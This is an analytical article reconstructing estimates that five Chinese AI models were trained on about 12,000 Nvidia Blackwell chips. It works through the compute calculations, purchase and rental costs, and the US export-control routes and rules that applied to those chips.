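The table compares the estimates Unemployment Labs gave on 12 November with the figures Antipov reported on 16 November. Antipov gives figures for only two of the models and does not mention the earlier estimates.

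| Model | Range, 12 November | Best estimate, 12 November | Reported on 16 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 250–4,500 | 1,000–1,500 | – |
| V4-Pro | 750–6,000 | 2,000–2,500 | about 3,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 1,000–8,000 | 2,000–3,000 | about 4,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 200–2,000 | 500–600 | – |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 400–6,500 | 1,100–1,650 | – |

Both later figures are higher than the earlier best estimates but well inside the earlier ranges. Some of the inputs behind them are much firmer than others:

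| Input | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | Kimi K3 | MiniMax-M3 and Ling-3.1-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | disclosed: 13 billion | disclosed: 49 billion | disclosed: 104.2 billion | calculable from the weights |
| Training tokens | disclosed: 32 trillion | disclosed: 33 trillion | guessed | apparently guessed |
| Chip type | inferred | inferred | inferred | inferred |
| Utilization | guessed: 35% | guessed: 35% | guessed: 35% | guessed: 35% |
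| Duration | guessed: 6–8 weeks | guessed: 2–3 months | guessed: 2–3 months | guessed: 2–3 months |

DePue inferred the chip types from the fingerprints, and Unemployment Labs lists no hardware disclosure by the developer for any of these five models.

### DeepSeek-V4-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro

DeepSeek released previews of both V4 models in April 2026. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Flash has 284 billion weights, uses 13 billion of them for each token and was trained on 32 trillion tokens. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, uses 49 billion for each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Both models were trained on more than twice as much text as V3, but V4-Flash took less compute than V3 because it uses only about a third as many weights per token.

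DeepSeek was much less open about the hardware. For V3 it gave the chip type, the number of chips and the GPU-hours, but the V4 report's chapters on infrastructure and pre-training contain none of these. DeepSeek does say there that it tested one program, which lets chips exchange data while they calculate, on both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend accelerators. The speed gains it reports from the program are for running models, so they are not evidence that it trained V4 on Ascend chips.

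The token counts are public, so anyone can repeat most of DePue's calculation. The figures below use BF16 peak speeds, 35% utilization and DePue's assumed durations.

| | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| GPU-hours | 880,000 (B200) | 3.1 million (GB200) |
| Chips by the formula | 660–870 | 1,430–2,140 |
| DePue's best estimate, 12 November | 1,000–1,500 | 2,000–2,500 |

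The formula gives fewer chips than DePue's best estimates, especially for V4-Flash, so DePue must have allowed for something the formula leaves out. Using 1,000 to 1,500 chips for six to eight weeks would mean utilization of only 20% to 23%.

V4-Flash's smaller experts could lower its utilization. A chip that hosts an expert needs enough arithmetic to stay busy while the next tokens arrive from other chips. DeepSeek calculates that V4-Pro's experts do 6,144 FLOP for each byte of communication. The same formula gives 4,096 for V4-Flash, so its chips are more likely to wait. But DeepSeek also found that communication takes less time than arithmetic in these layers, and that good software can overlap nearly all of it with the arithmetic.

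Training V4-Pro on 2,000 to 2,500 chips would take 51 to 64 days, around the short end of the assumed two to three months. The 3,000 chips reported on 16 November would take 43 days at 35% utilization, or two months at 25%. DeepSeek had disclosed the model's size and the amount of training data, so DePue's increase to 3,000 must come from a shorter run, a lower utilization or an allowance for work that the formula leaves out.

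DeepSeek's account of the training gives some support to a lower utilization. DeepSeek had to return to earlier versions of V4's weights after sudden jumps in the model's error, which it did not have to do with V3. One remedy slowed training by about 20% while active, though DeepSeek switched it on only for a while after each jump. A new way of connecting the model's layers made the main part of each training step 6.7% longer.

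The formula also omits V4's post-training. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them all. Post-training probably took a larger share of the compute for V4 than for V3, but the share is unknown.

Four-bit arithmetic probably didn't reduce the number of chips DeepSeek needed. DeepSeek introduced FP4 weights only in post-training and combined them with 8-bit inputs. On current chips, that combination runs no faster than ordinary FP8.

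V4-Flash has the widest range of the five models, from 250 to 4,500 chips, even though DeepSeek disclosed the model's size and training data. At 35% utilization, pre-training would take about five months on 250 chips, which is slow but possible, and eight days on 4,500. If 4,500 chips took a month, their utilization would be below 10%, so the top of the range is hard to believe for pre-training alone.

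### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released its weights on 26 July, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on how models find information in long texts. K3 has 2.78 trillion weights and uses 104.2 billion of them for each token, more than twice as many as V4-Pro does. Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an analysis by Tencent's technology news service, notes that Moonshot did not disclose the number of training tokens, GPU-hours or chips, or the type of chip.

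In its launch post, Kimi (2026) reports that K3 has about 2.5 times the "scaling efficiency" of Moonshot's earlier model K2, meaning that K3 gets more ability out of the same amount of compute. Dividing the chip estimate by 2.5 would be a mistake, because this gain does not reduce the compute needed to process each token.

K3's design should make the formula fairly accurate for long texts, because only 24 of the model's 93 layers compare each token with all earlier ones. The other 69 keep a running summary of fixed size.

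### How many tokens the K3 estimates imply

Solving the formula for the number of tokens shows what each chip estimate implies about K3's training data. The results are a back-calculation, not DePue's own inputs:

1. A GB200 peaks at 2.5 quadrillion FLOP per second in BF16, and 35% of that is 875 trillion.
2. Over 75 days, the middle of the assumed duration, one chip does 5.67 × 10²¹ FLOP.
3. The midpoint of the 12 November estimate, 2,500 chips, gives 1.42 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The later figure of 4,500 gives 2.55 × 10²⁵.
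4. K3 needs 6 × 104.2 billion, or about 625 billion, FLOP per token.
5. Dividing the totals by this number gives about 23 trillion tokens for 2,500 chips and 41 trillion for 4,500.

The next table runs the calculation forwards for four possible token counts. At 75 days, each extra trillion tokens adds about 110 chips.

| Training tokens | 60 days | 75 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion (as for K2) | 2,140 | 1,710 | 1,420 |
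| 23 trillion | 3,170 | 2,540 | 2,110 |
| 33 trillion (as for V4-Pro) | 4,550 | 3,640 | 3,030 |
| 41 trillion | 5,650 | 4,520 | 3,770 |

A count of 23 trillion tokens is more plausible than 41 trillion. Moonshot used 15.5 trillion for K2 a year earlier, according to *Kimi K2* (2025), and 23 trillion would be about one and a half times that. DeepSeek's 33 trillion shows that a Chinese company could collect far more by the spring of 2026, but 41 trillion would be a quarter more than DeepSeek's total. The later chip figure doesn't require 41 trillion tokens either, since 33 trillion tokens and a two-month run also give about 4,500 chips.

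Comparing K3 with V4-Pro gives a similar answer. K3 takes 2.13 times as much arithmetic per token. DePue's figures of 16 November were 4,500 chips for K3 and 3,000 for V4-Pro. If DePue assumed the same duration and utilization for both models, these figures imply that K3 was trained on about 23 trillion tokens. DePue may have raised both estimates for the same reason, without much changing the guess about K3's training data.

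The main argument for a higher K3 token count is the number of training tokens per active weight. DeepSeek used 400 for V3 and about 670 for V4-Pro. According to *Kimi K3*, in the newsletter arxiviq, K2 had 32.6 billion active weights, which works out to about 475 tokens per active weight. K3 would have only 220 if it was trained on 23 trillion tokens, but 390 if it was trained on 41 trillion.

Companies don't have to keep this ratio constant, and one short of chips may prefer a larger model trained on less text. But *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, from another newsletter, genaiassembling, interprets Moonshot's technical report as an argument for more pre-training, through bigger models and more data, so a count of around 30 trillion would not be surprising. Training on that much data would take roughly 2,750 to 4,150 chips over two to three months, which lies mostly between DePue's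 two estimates.

The chip count could also be too low because of post-training. According to genaiassembling, Moonshot trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort, then combined their abilities in K3. It also created 51.2 million small virtual machines in which models could practise and take tests. Virtual machines run mainly on ordinary processors, but the models working in them need accelerators.

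### Doubts about Moonshot's access to GB200s

Before DePue's report, some analysts expected Moonshot to have used older or weaker chips. The Tencent analysis on Wallstreetcn put Moonshot's resources in the same range as DeepSeek's. It assumed that Moonshot had enough chips to equal several thousand Hoppers, but probably didn't have GB200 NVL72 systems (racks of 72 linked GPUs) to deploy on a large scale.

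This is compatible with DePue's estimate in computing power, since 2,500 GB200s have about the same peak BF16 speed as 6,300 H100s, but the two differ on the type of chip. K3's fingerprint, which DePue reproduced on a real GB200, is good evidence that Moonshot had at least some GB200s or GB300s. White House adviser Michael Kratsios also said in July that the company had acquired servers with GB300s, according to Tom's Hardware. The analysis may still be right about the scale, because a fingerprint doesn't show whether Moonshot had one rack or the 35 that 2,500 GPUs would fill.

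According to the same analysis, fitting K3 in memory does not require a large cluster. Its weights take up about 5.56 terabytes at two bytes each, which would fit on just over 70 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory. Training needs several times more memory, but the author thinks a thousand or so chips would provide enough. At 35% utilization, though, 1,000 H100s would need nearly 16 months to train on 23 trillion tokens, so Moonshot would have had to start long before it released K2.

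James (2026), in *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3*, took Moonshot's disclosures as a sign that it used export-grade Nvidia chips and chips from another, unnamed vendor. But Moonshot's launch post mentions such chips as equipment for testing the finished model. It lists Hopper GPUs, GPUs from an "alternative vendor", and the H20 and L20, which are weaker Nvidia chips for the Chinese market. A company with a few thousand Blackwells would have good reason to test on other chips and keep the Blackwells for training.

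The launch post also recommends running K3 on groups of at least 64 accelerators with very fast links between them. An ordinary server links eight, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack links 72. Moonshot's engineers had evidently considered systems of this kind, but other companies make them too.

### MiniMax-M3

DePue's best estimate for MiniMax-M3 is 500 to 600 chips, the lowest of the five. At 35% utilization, that many B200s would perform roughly 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two to three months. That is about enough to train a model with 15 billion active parameters on 31 trillion tokens, or one with 23 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens.

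M3 would then have taken slightly more compute than V4-Flash, although DePue's best estimate of the number of chips is twice as high for V4-Flash. Most of that difference comes from the assumed training time and utilization. With the two to three months and 35% utilization assumed for M3, V4-Flash would have needed only 410 to 610 chips.

For comparison, the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) discloses the compute budget for a South Korean model, which was based on 512 Blackwell B200s running for about 70 days. The model has 688 billion weights, of which 33 billion are active. At 35% utilization, this cluster could process about 12 trillion tokens in that time.

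A cluster of the size DePue estimates for MiniMax can therefore train a large modern model. The 70 days also fall within the two to three months DePue assumes, but the Korean plan comes from a government-backed project and may be weak evidence of how a Chinese start-up schedules its training.

### Ling-3.1-flash

DePue's best estimate for Ling-3.1-flash amounts to 1,100 chips for three months or 1,650 for two. On GB200s, either comes to about 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the training compute of V4-Flash and more than three-quarters that of V4-Pro.

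That is a lot of compute for a model called "flash", a name that DeepSeek uses for the smaller and cheaper of its two V4 models. To use this much, Ling-3.1-flash would need about 42 billion active weights if it trained on 30 trillion tokens, or about 96 trillion tokens if it had 13 billion active weights, like V4-Flash. The second figure is nearly three times the number of tokens used for V4-Pro. Ant Group may use the name for larger models, or the estimate could rest on a poor guess about the training data. A quick first check would be to compare the estimate with the model's number of active weights, which anyone can work out from the published files.

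The range for Ling-3.1-flash also suggests great uncertainty. Its upper end of 6,500 chips is higher than V4-Pro's 6,000, although its best estimate is only a little more than half of V4-Pro's.

Ant Group and MiniMax probably had their Blackwells running while they were still finishing their previous models on Hoppers. Ant Group released Ling-3.0-flash, which has a Hopper fingerprint, in August, only two months before Ling-3.1-flash. If pre-training the newer model took two to three months, and post-training followed, Ant Group must have started it before or around the release of the older one. MiniMax also left two months between M2.7, released in April with a Hopper fingerprint, and M3, released in June. If the companies waited until the older model was out, the Blackwell runs were shorter than DePue assumed and needed more chips.

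## How five runs add up to about 12,000

The total of about 12,000 chips is higher than the sum of the best estimates that DePue first published. On 12 November, those estimates for the five runs added up to between 6,600 and 9,250 chips, using the lower or upper figure for each run. Four days later, the central figure had risen by about half, and the range around it was much narrower.

| | Central figure | Range |
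|---|---|---|
| Sum of the five runs, 12 November | 6,600–9,250 | 2,600–27,000 |
| Total given by Antipov, 16 November | about 12,000 | 7,000–22,000 |

### What changed between 12 and 16 November

DePue must have raised the estimates for individual runs, because the old best estimates don't total 12,000 however they are added. The newer figures for Kimi K3 and V4-Pro total 7,500 chips. That leaves about 4,500 for V4-Flash, MiniMax-M3 and Ling-3.1-flash, compared with 2,600 to 3,750 in the first version.

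DePue probably raised the figures between 13 and 16 November. *Six Chinese AI Models Show Blackwell GPU Fingerprints*, a 13 November news post by the software company Emergent, still gives the original 500 to 3,000 chips per run. Owen, who read the report on 14 November, gives it a shorter title than it had on 12 November, so DePue may have edited the page by then. Antipov gives the new figures but doesn't explain the increase, and DePue's reason for it is unclear.

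The numbers are consistent with DePue having made the same correction to all five runs. For V4-Pro, the uncorrected formula gives 1,430 to 2,140 chips, assuming 35% utilization and two to three months of training. The later figure of 3,000 is about 1.7 times the midpoint of that range. The next table multiplies the estimates for all five runs by 1.7. It starts from the uncorrected formula for the two V4 models, because DeepSeek disclosed their token counts, and from the midpoint of DePue's first best estimate for the other three.

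| Run | Starting figure | Multiplied by 1.7 | Reported on 16 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 765 | 1,300 | – |
| V4-Pro | 1,785 | 3,030 | about 3,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,500 | 4,250 | about 4,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 550 | 940 | – |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 1,375 | 2,340 | – |
| Total | 6,975 | 11,860 | about 12,000 |

V4-Pro matches because the factor of 1.7 comes from it, but K3 and the total did not have to match so closely. Lowering utilization from 35% to about 21% would produce a factor of about 1.7, as would shortening a 75-day run to 44 days, adding 70% for post-training, or combining smaller changes of each kind.

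This is a reconstruction from a few rounded numbers, and other explanations are possible. For instance, DePue may have made a smaller correction to all the runs and also decided that Moonshot used more training data for K3.

If DePue reached the new total only by shortening the runs, the companies needed more chips at once but no more GPU-hours. If DePue instead lowered the utilization or added post-training, the five models took about 70% more GPU-hours than the plain formula gives.

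### Why "up to 12,000" is wrong

DePue's central estimate is about 12,000 accelerators, and the top of the range is 22,000. Writing "up to 12,000" would therefore misstate the estimate by presenting its most likely figure as a maximum.

The range of 7,000 to 22,000 chips is nearly even in proportion, since 12,000 is about 1.7 times the low end and the high end is about 1.8 times 12,000. In number of chips, it extends 5,000 below the central figure and 10,000 above it, which is normal for an estimate made by multiplying and dividing. For a run estimated at 2,000 chips, halving the assumed utilization would add 2,000 chips, while doubling it would remove only 1,000.

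DePue presented all of these figures as rough. The table of 12 November is headed "Rough scale of each training run", and Owen writes that the report plainly states a lack of confidence in its GPU numbers. Antipov reports the same doubt about the costs, and calls 12,000 an assumption rather than an established number of chips bought or rented.

### Adding up the uncertainty

Adding the lowest figure from 12 November for each of the five runs gives 2,600 chips, and adding the highest gives 27,000. The total would reach either extreme only if DePue was wrong about all five runs in the same direction and by the largest amount.

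That is unlikely when the errors are independent, as with the throw of five dice. The total can be anything from 5 to 30, but it falls between 11 and 24 in about 94% of throws, because high numbers on some dice usually offset low numbers on others. All five dice show a six only once in 7,776 throws. If someone instead throws one die and multiplies the result by five, nothing offsets a high number, and the total is 30 once in every six throws.

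DePue's errors probably lie between these two cases. The guesses about training data concern different companies, so DePue could easily have guessed too high for Moonshot and too low for Ant Group. Emergent confirms that DePue estimated the token counts for all the companies except DeepSeek. According to its article, the estimates came from analysing the weights. Weights don't show how many tokens a model was trained on, so DePue must also have relied on other assumptions.

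Utilization and duration are more likely to produce errors in the same direction. DePue assumed 35% utilization for every run and a duration of two to three months for four of the five. One company may have done better than 35% and another worse, so the errors move together only if the guess is wrong for a reason that affected all the companies. For example, new Blackwell software could have slowed all four companies, or Chinese developers in general could train for less than two months, as DeepSeek did with V3.

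The midpoints of the first version's best estimates add up to about 7,900 chips. If all four companies reached only 25% utilization, the total would rise to 11,100, most of the way to the later figure. If DeepSeek reached 45% and the other three reached 25%, the total would be about 8,900, because DeepSeek's smaller need would offset part of the increase from the others.

A fuller calculation can combine all five ranges of 12 November, but its results are approximate and it needs two assumptions that DePue did not state. The first is that each range has a 90% chance of containing the true number. The second is that errors are symmetrical in proportion, so a run is as likely to have needed twice the middle figure as half of it.

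| How the errors relate | 90% range for the total | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5,700–19,000 | 3.3 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 3,600–23,000 | 6.4 |
| All in step | 2,600–27,000 | 10.4 |

The top of the range reported on 16 November, 7,000 to 22,000, is about 3.1 times the bottom, which makes the range slightly narrower than it would be even if the errors in the five runs' estimates were independent. If those errors had a correlation of 0.5, with the same uncertainty about each run, the range around 12,000 would be roughly 4,700 to 31,000.

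DePue may have had good reason to narrow the ranges for individual runs. The original range for V4-Flash, for example, was implausibly wide. But if DePue narrowed only the total, by treating the runs as independent, the total range of 7,000 to 22,000 understates the uncertainty, because utilization and duration affect every run and nobody outside the companies has measured either.

Independent errors also raise the median of the total. A run can exceed its estimate by more chips than it can fall short, so one large excess can outweigh moderate shortfalls in other runs. In the calculation above, the medians for the five runs add up to about 8,300, but the median of the combined estimate is nearly 10,000. A better method of adding could therefore account for part of the increase to 12,000, though it would not explain the higher figures for K3 and V4-Pro.

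### Counting the same chips twice

The total adds up the chips used in each of five training runs, so it may be higher than the number of separate chips. If a company trains one model on 2,000 chips in the spring and another on the same 2,000 in the summer, this method gives 4,000.

DeepSeek is the only company with two runs in the total. Using the best estimates of 12 November, it needed 3,000 to 4,000 Blackwells if it used a separate cluster for each V4 model, or 2,000 to 2,500 if it trained both on one cluster. The release dates give little indication of which it did, because DeepSeek had sixteen months between V3 and V4 and could have trained the two models one after the other.

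DeepSeek's V4-Flash and V4-Pro have different fingerprints, which suggests that the company trained them on separate clusters. If so, the total doesn't count any of DeepSeek's chips twice. But the company could have initialized V4-Flash on one machine and then trained it on V4-Pro's cluster, in which case the total would count some chips twice.

The other three runs belong to three different companies, which could have shared chips only by renting them in turn. The dates and layouts would allow this. V4-Pro, K3 and Ling-3.1-flash all fit the GB200 or GB300 and came out in April, July and October. V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3 both fit the B200 or B300 and came out in April and June, which would have been a tighter schedule.

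In this extreme case, the five runs would have needed only enough GB200s for the largest of the three GB200 runs and enough B200s for the larger of the two B200 runs. On the figures of 12 November, that is 2,000 to 3,000 chips for K3 plus 1,000 to 1,500 for V4-Flash, or 3,000 to 4,500 in total, less than half of the 6,600 to 9,250 for all five runs added together. There is no evidence that the four companies passed the same machines along, and it would be a strange coincidence if they had. But fingerprints and release dates alone cannot rule it out, because a fingerprint identifies only the type of chip, not the individual chip.

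Kimi K3.1-Pro raises the same problem. If Moonshot trained it from scratch, the total leaves out a whole run. But the company would not have needed more hardware, since the cluster that trained K3 was presumably free by the summer.

### What the chips would cost to buy

Unemployment Labs puts the price of a Blackwell at roughly $70,000. The figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 of the chips, which the Chinese company ByteDance would use in Malaysia, would cost more than $2.5 billion. Dividing $2.5 billion by 36,000 gives about $69,400 per chip.

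The $70,000 may cover more than the chip. The project's 36,000 GPUs would fill exactly 500 racks of 72, at $5 million per rack, so it may consist of complete GB200-type racks with their processors, cables and cooling. A buyer needs all of these for training, so $70,000 per GPU is a reasonable figure for V4-Pro, K3 and Ling-3.1-flash. The B200s and B300s that fit V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3 also come in ordinary eight-GPU servers, which may cost more or less per chip. A company that bought its Blackwells from smugglers would probably have paid more.

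At $70,000 each, the different chip counts give these totals:

| Chips | Cost |
|---|---|
| 6,600–9,250 (best estimates, 12 November) | $460–650 million |
| 7,000 (bottom of the later range) | $490 million |
| 12,000 (later central figure) | $840 million |
| 22,000 (top of the later range) | $1.54 billion |

In the first version, DePue put the combined cost of the five clusters at "more than half a billion dollars", which fits the chip counts from the same day. Antipov still gives that cost alongside the newer total of 12,000 chips, but it was probably left over from the first version. The cost that matches 12,000 chips is $840 million. That is more than half a billion, but describing it that way would be odd, since at exactly half a billion each chip would cost only about $42,000.

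Emergent makes a different mistake by giving $150–200 million as the cost for each company. DePue gave that figure for the largest of the five clusters. MiniMax's 500 to 600 chips would cost about $35–42 million, and K3's 4,500 chips would now cost $315 million.

DePue also wrote on 12 November that the companies' total spending on export-controlled GPUs was "likely in the billions of dollars". This guess does not come from the formula for the five runs. Two billion dollars would buy about 28,600 Blackwells at the same price, more than twice the 12,000 estimated for those runs. The guess may well be right, because companies also need chips for experiments and for serving users, and export controls can also cover older Hopper chips.

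### What they would cost to rent

The purchase price is a poor measure of the cost of training the five models, because the chips can be used for years. Running 12,000 chips for three months, or 91 days, uses 26.2 million GPU-hours. If the chips last three years in constant use, those three months account for a twelfth of the $840 million purchase price, or $70 million, not including electricity, buildings and staff.

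A company could also have rented the chips. Each would run for 2,184 hours in 91 days, so renting would cost less than buying unless the price exceeded about $32 per GPU-hour. Allen used $2 per GPU-hour for the H800s that trained DeepSeek-V3. A B200 does about 2.25 times as much arithmetic per second as an H800, so at $4.50 per GPU-hour it would provide the same computation per dollar. The table applies these prices, and a higher one, to all 12,000 chips.

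| Price per GPU-hour | Rent for 91 days | Share of the purchase price |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $52 million | 6% |
| $4.50 | $118 million | 14% |
| $10 | $262 million | 31% |
| $32 | $840 million | 100% |

The $4.50 is converted from an old Hopper price, and what a Chinese company pays to rent Blackwells depends on supply, contract length and the owner's legal risk. But even at $10, renting for a single training run costs less than a third as much as buying. At $4.50, a company would have to use the chips continuously for about 21 months before the rent exceeded the purchase price. However, an owner of several thousand linked GPUs may refuse to rent them out for only three months, and the company would then have to pay for time it doesn't need or find other work for the chips.

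Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, reported the US government's claim that Moonshot had bought Blackwell systems and also rented time on foreign clouds. If Moonshot rented some of K3's 4,500 chips, the $315 million for those chips is more than it spent on hardware for that run, by an amount that depends on how many it rented.

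## How each company could have reached the chips

DePue estimated how many Blackwells each company used. The estimate contains no evidence about who owned the chips, which country they were in or whether anyone broke US export law, though readers can easily draw conclusions about all three from a total of 12,000 restricted chips.

Suppose a Beijing start-up trains a model on 2,000 B200s. If it rents them from a data centre in Thailand, it owns no chips, none of them is in China, and the arrangement was probably legal until November 2026. If it rents them from a Chinese cloud company that had them smuggled in, it still owns none, but the chips are in China and someone has broken the law. If it buys them for its own data centre in Malaysia, it owns 2,000 chips outside China and needs a US licence for them. A B200 has 148 streaming multiprocessors wherever it is, so the model's weights would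 carry the same fingerprint in all three cases.

Any conclusion about the chips' ownership, location or legality therefore needs evidence from outside the models' weights. There is some evidence for DeepSeek and Moonshot, nearly all from unnamed sources or US officials, but almost none for MiniMax and Ant Group.

### Four routes to a Blackwell

| Route | Does the AI company own the chips? | Are they in China? | Legal position while the five models were in training |
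|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed sale | Yes | Yes | Legal, but nobody has reported a licence for Blackwells |
| Smuggling | Yes, unless it rents them from another buyer | Yes | Illegal |
| Purchase through a foreign subsidiary | Yes, indirectly | No | Licence required, according to the US government, though buyers may have found a loophole |
| Renting abroad | No | No | Probably legal in most cases |

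A licensed sale is the least likely route. In January, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its export policy through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), the bureau used to presume that it would refuse licences for chips such as the H200 and now decides case by case. The exporter must certify that American customers have enough supply, have a third party test the chips in the United States, and check who will use them, including remotely. The relaxed policy does not cover Blackwells, which are much faster than the H200.

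Smuggling usually starts with a sale that looks legal. A buyer in a country where Nvidia may sell Blackwells takes delivery, and someone then moves the chips to China without a licence. US export controls still apply to the chips after the first sale, so moving them this way is a breach even if no American is involved. The rules also forbid knowingly using an illegally exported chip, so a Chinese AI company could break them without shipping anything itself.

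The rules for foreign subsidiaries were less clear in practice. The bureau has required a licence for sales to Chinese-headquartered firms and their subsidiaries anywhere in the world since November 2023, according to Quartz (2026). But in May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. Some sellers may have concluded that they could supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country like Malaysia without a licence.

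The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) rejected that reading in guidance issued on 31 May 2026. The licence requirement for Chinese-owned firms predated the Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule had never suspended the requirement. investingLive (2026) reported that Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called the situation a loophole and thought overseas subsidiaries had very likely used it to buy Blackwells at scale.

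The bureau and McGuire both allow that subsidiaries could have bought Blackwells without licences, and disagree mainly about how to characterise those purchases. The bureau considers them illegal, even if the sellers thought otherwise. However, the guidance did not require data centres to switch off chips they had already installed, so a subsidiary that bought Blackwells in 2025 could have kept training models on them throughout 2026.

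Renting had the firmest legal basis. The chips stay in the data centre, and the customer receives only the results. In January 2009 the bureau issued an opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to export controls, and confirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that US export controls therefore did not stop data centres from serving customers in countries they could not have shipped the chips to.

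The rules still left room for argument about data centres built around one Chinese customer. The older requirement applies to chips that are "for" a company headquartered in China. If a Malaysian operator orders 2,000 Blackwells because a company in Beijing has promised to rent all of them, a lawyer could argue that the chips are for the Beijing company. The argument is much weaker if the operator already had the chips and rents them to whoever pays.

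### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

A week after DePue's report, the Commerce Department restricted the rental route. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires an exporter to have a licence for advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to give Chinese-headquartered companies a "significant volume" of computing power. In US export law, "knowing" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an exporter cannot protect itself by not asking. The restriction applies to data centres anywhere in the world and also covers customers from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo.

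An operator that starts serving Chinese customers after receiving its chips also needs a licence. Operators that were already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". The bureau will consider applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos to users of online shops and social media.

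The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. A Thai data-centre operator that wants new Blackwells now needs a licence even if it has no Chinese customers.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), computing power counts as "significant" above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, using whichever format gives the highest result. A B200 does 2,250 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 36,000. The table uses the same calculation for the dense speeds listed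 earlier.

| GPU | TPP | GPUs that reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | about 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| B300 | 56,000 | 214 |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 300 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 |

It takes fewer B300s or GB300s to reach the threshold because of their fast 4-bit arithmetic, which adds little to ordinary training. A company training in BF16 could therefore get about 50% more computing power from 333 B200s than from 214 B300s without crossing the threshold.

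All of DePue's best estimates are above the threshold. The 500 to 600 chips for MiniMax-M3 would total 18 to 22 million TPP if they were B200s, and the 4,500 GB200s for Kimi K3 would total 180 million, fifteen times the threshold. A company could stay below the threshold by training on fewer chips for longer. The next table shows how long each model would take to train that way at 35% utilization. The training compute for the last three models comes from the estimates in earlier sections, including 23 trillion tokens for K3.

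| Model | Largest cluster below the threshold | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 333 B200s | 3.6 months |
| V4-Pro | 300 GB200s | 14 months |
| MiniMax-M3 | 333 B200s | 4 months |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 300 GB200s | 11 months |
| Kimi K3 | 300 GB200s | 21 months |

The rule would therefore have been a serious obstacle to training K3 or V4-Pro on rented chips, but only a minor one for V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3. Moonshot could not get around it by renting 300 chips at each of ten linked sites, because the threshold applies to linked data centres as a whole. Ten unlinked sites would stay below the threshold, but it would be hard to train one model across them.

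All five models were released before the rule took effect, so it matters mainly for their successors. However, Morrison Foerster's lawyers write that in the rule the bureau makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. If a court accepted those assertions, some of the older rental deals could turn out to have been illegal. The opinions of 2009 and 2014 count against the assertions, as does the bureau's own description of the measure as a "new control" that extends the existing ones. Exporters could reasonably argue that the government would not have needed a new control for something it had already prohibited.

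*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, names the Treasury and the National Security Council as the rule's authors, so the bureau did not write it alone.

### How much space and power the clusters would need

Whether a company could have rented or smuggled the estimated number of chips depends partly on their physical size. A server of eight B200s draws up to about 14 kilowatts, and a rack of 72 GB200s draws about 120 kilowatts. The table leaves out cooling and other equipment. For V4-Pro and Kimi K3, it includes both the best estimates from 12 November and the higher figures from 16 November.

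| Run | Chips | Equipment | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 1,000–1,500 | 125–188 servers | 1.8–2.7 MW |
| V4-Pro | 2,000–3,000 | 28–42 racks | 3.4–5.0 MW |
| Kimi K3 | 2,000–4,500 | 28–63 racks | 3.4–7.6 MW |
| MiniMax-M3 | 500–600 | 63–75 servers | 0.9–1.1 MW |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 1,100–1,650 | 16–23 racks | 1.9–2.8 MW |

Each of these clusters is small enough to rent at a single site. The 36,000 GPUs that ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia would fill 500 racks, about eight times as many as Moonshot's K3 would need at the top of its range.

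Smuggling the racks would be harder, probably because the companies that build and service them could notice. GB200 racks need liquid cooling and specialists to install them, and a supplier that has delivered 42 of them to one customer may want to see them running. Customs is less likely to notice. A full rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes, so the 42 racks for V4-Pro would weigh just under 60 tonnes and fit into a few shipping containers, and large ports handle thousands of containers a day. The smaller servers are air-cooled and much easier to move and resell.

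### DeepSeek

The best-documented allegation concerns DeepSeek. In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* put the number of Blackwells behind the company's next major model at "several thousand". In Bloomberg's summary of the alleged route, data centres in countries that permitted the sale installed the chips, companies that develop server equipment inspected the installations, and the systems were then taken apart and shipped to China.

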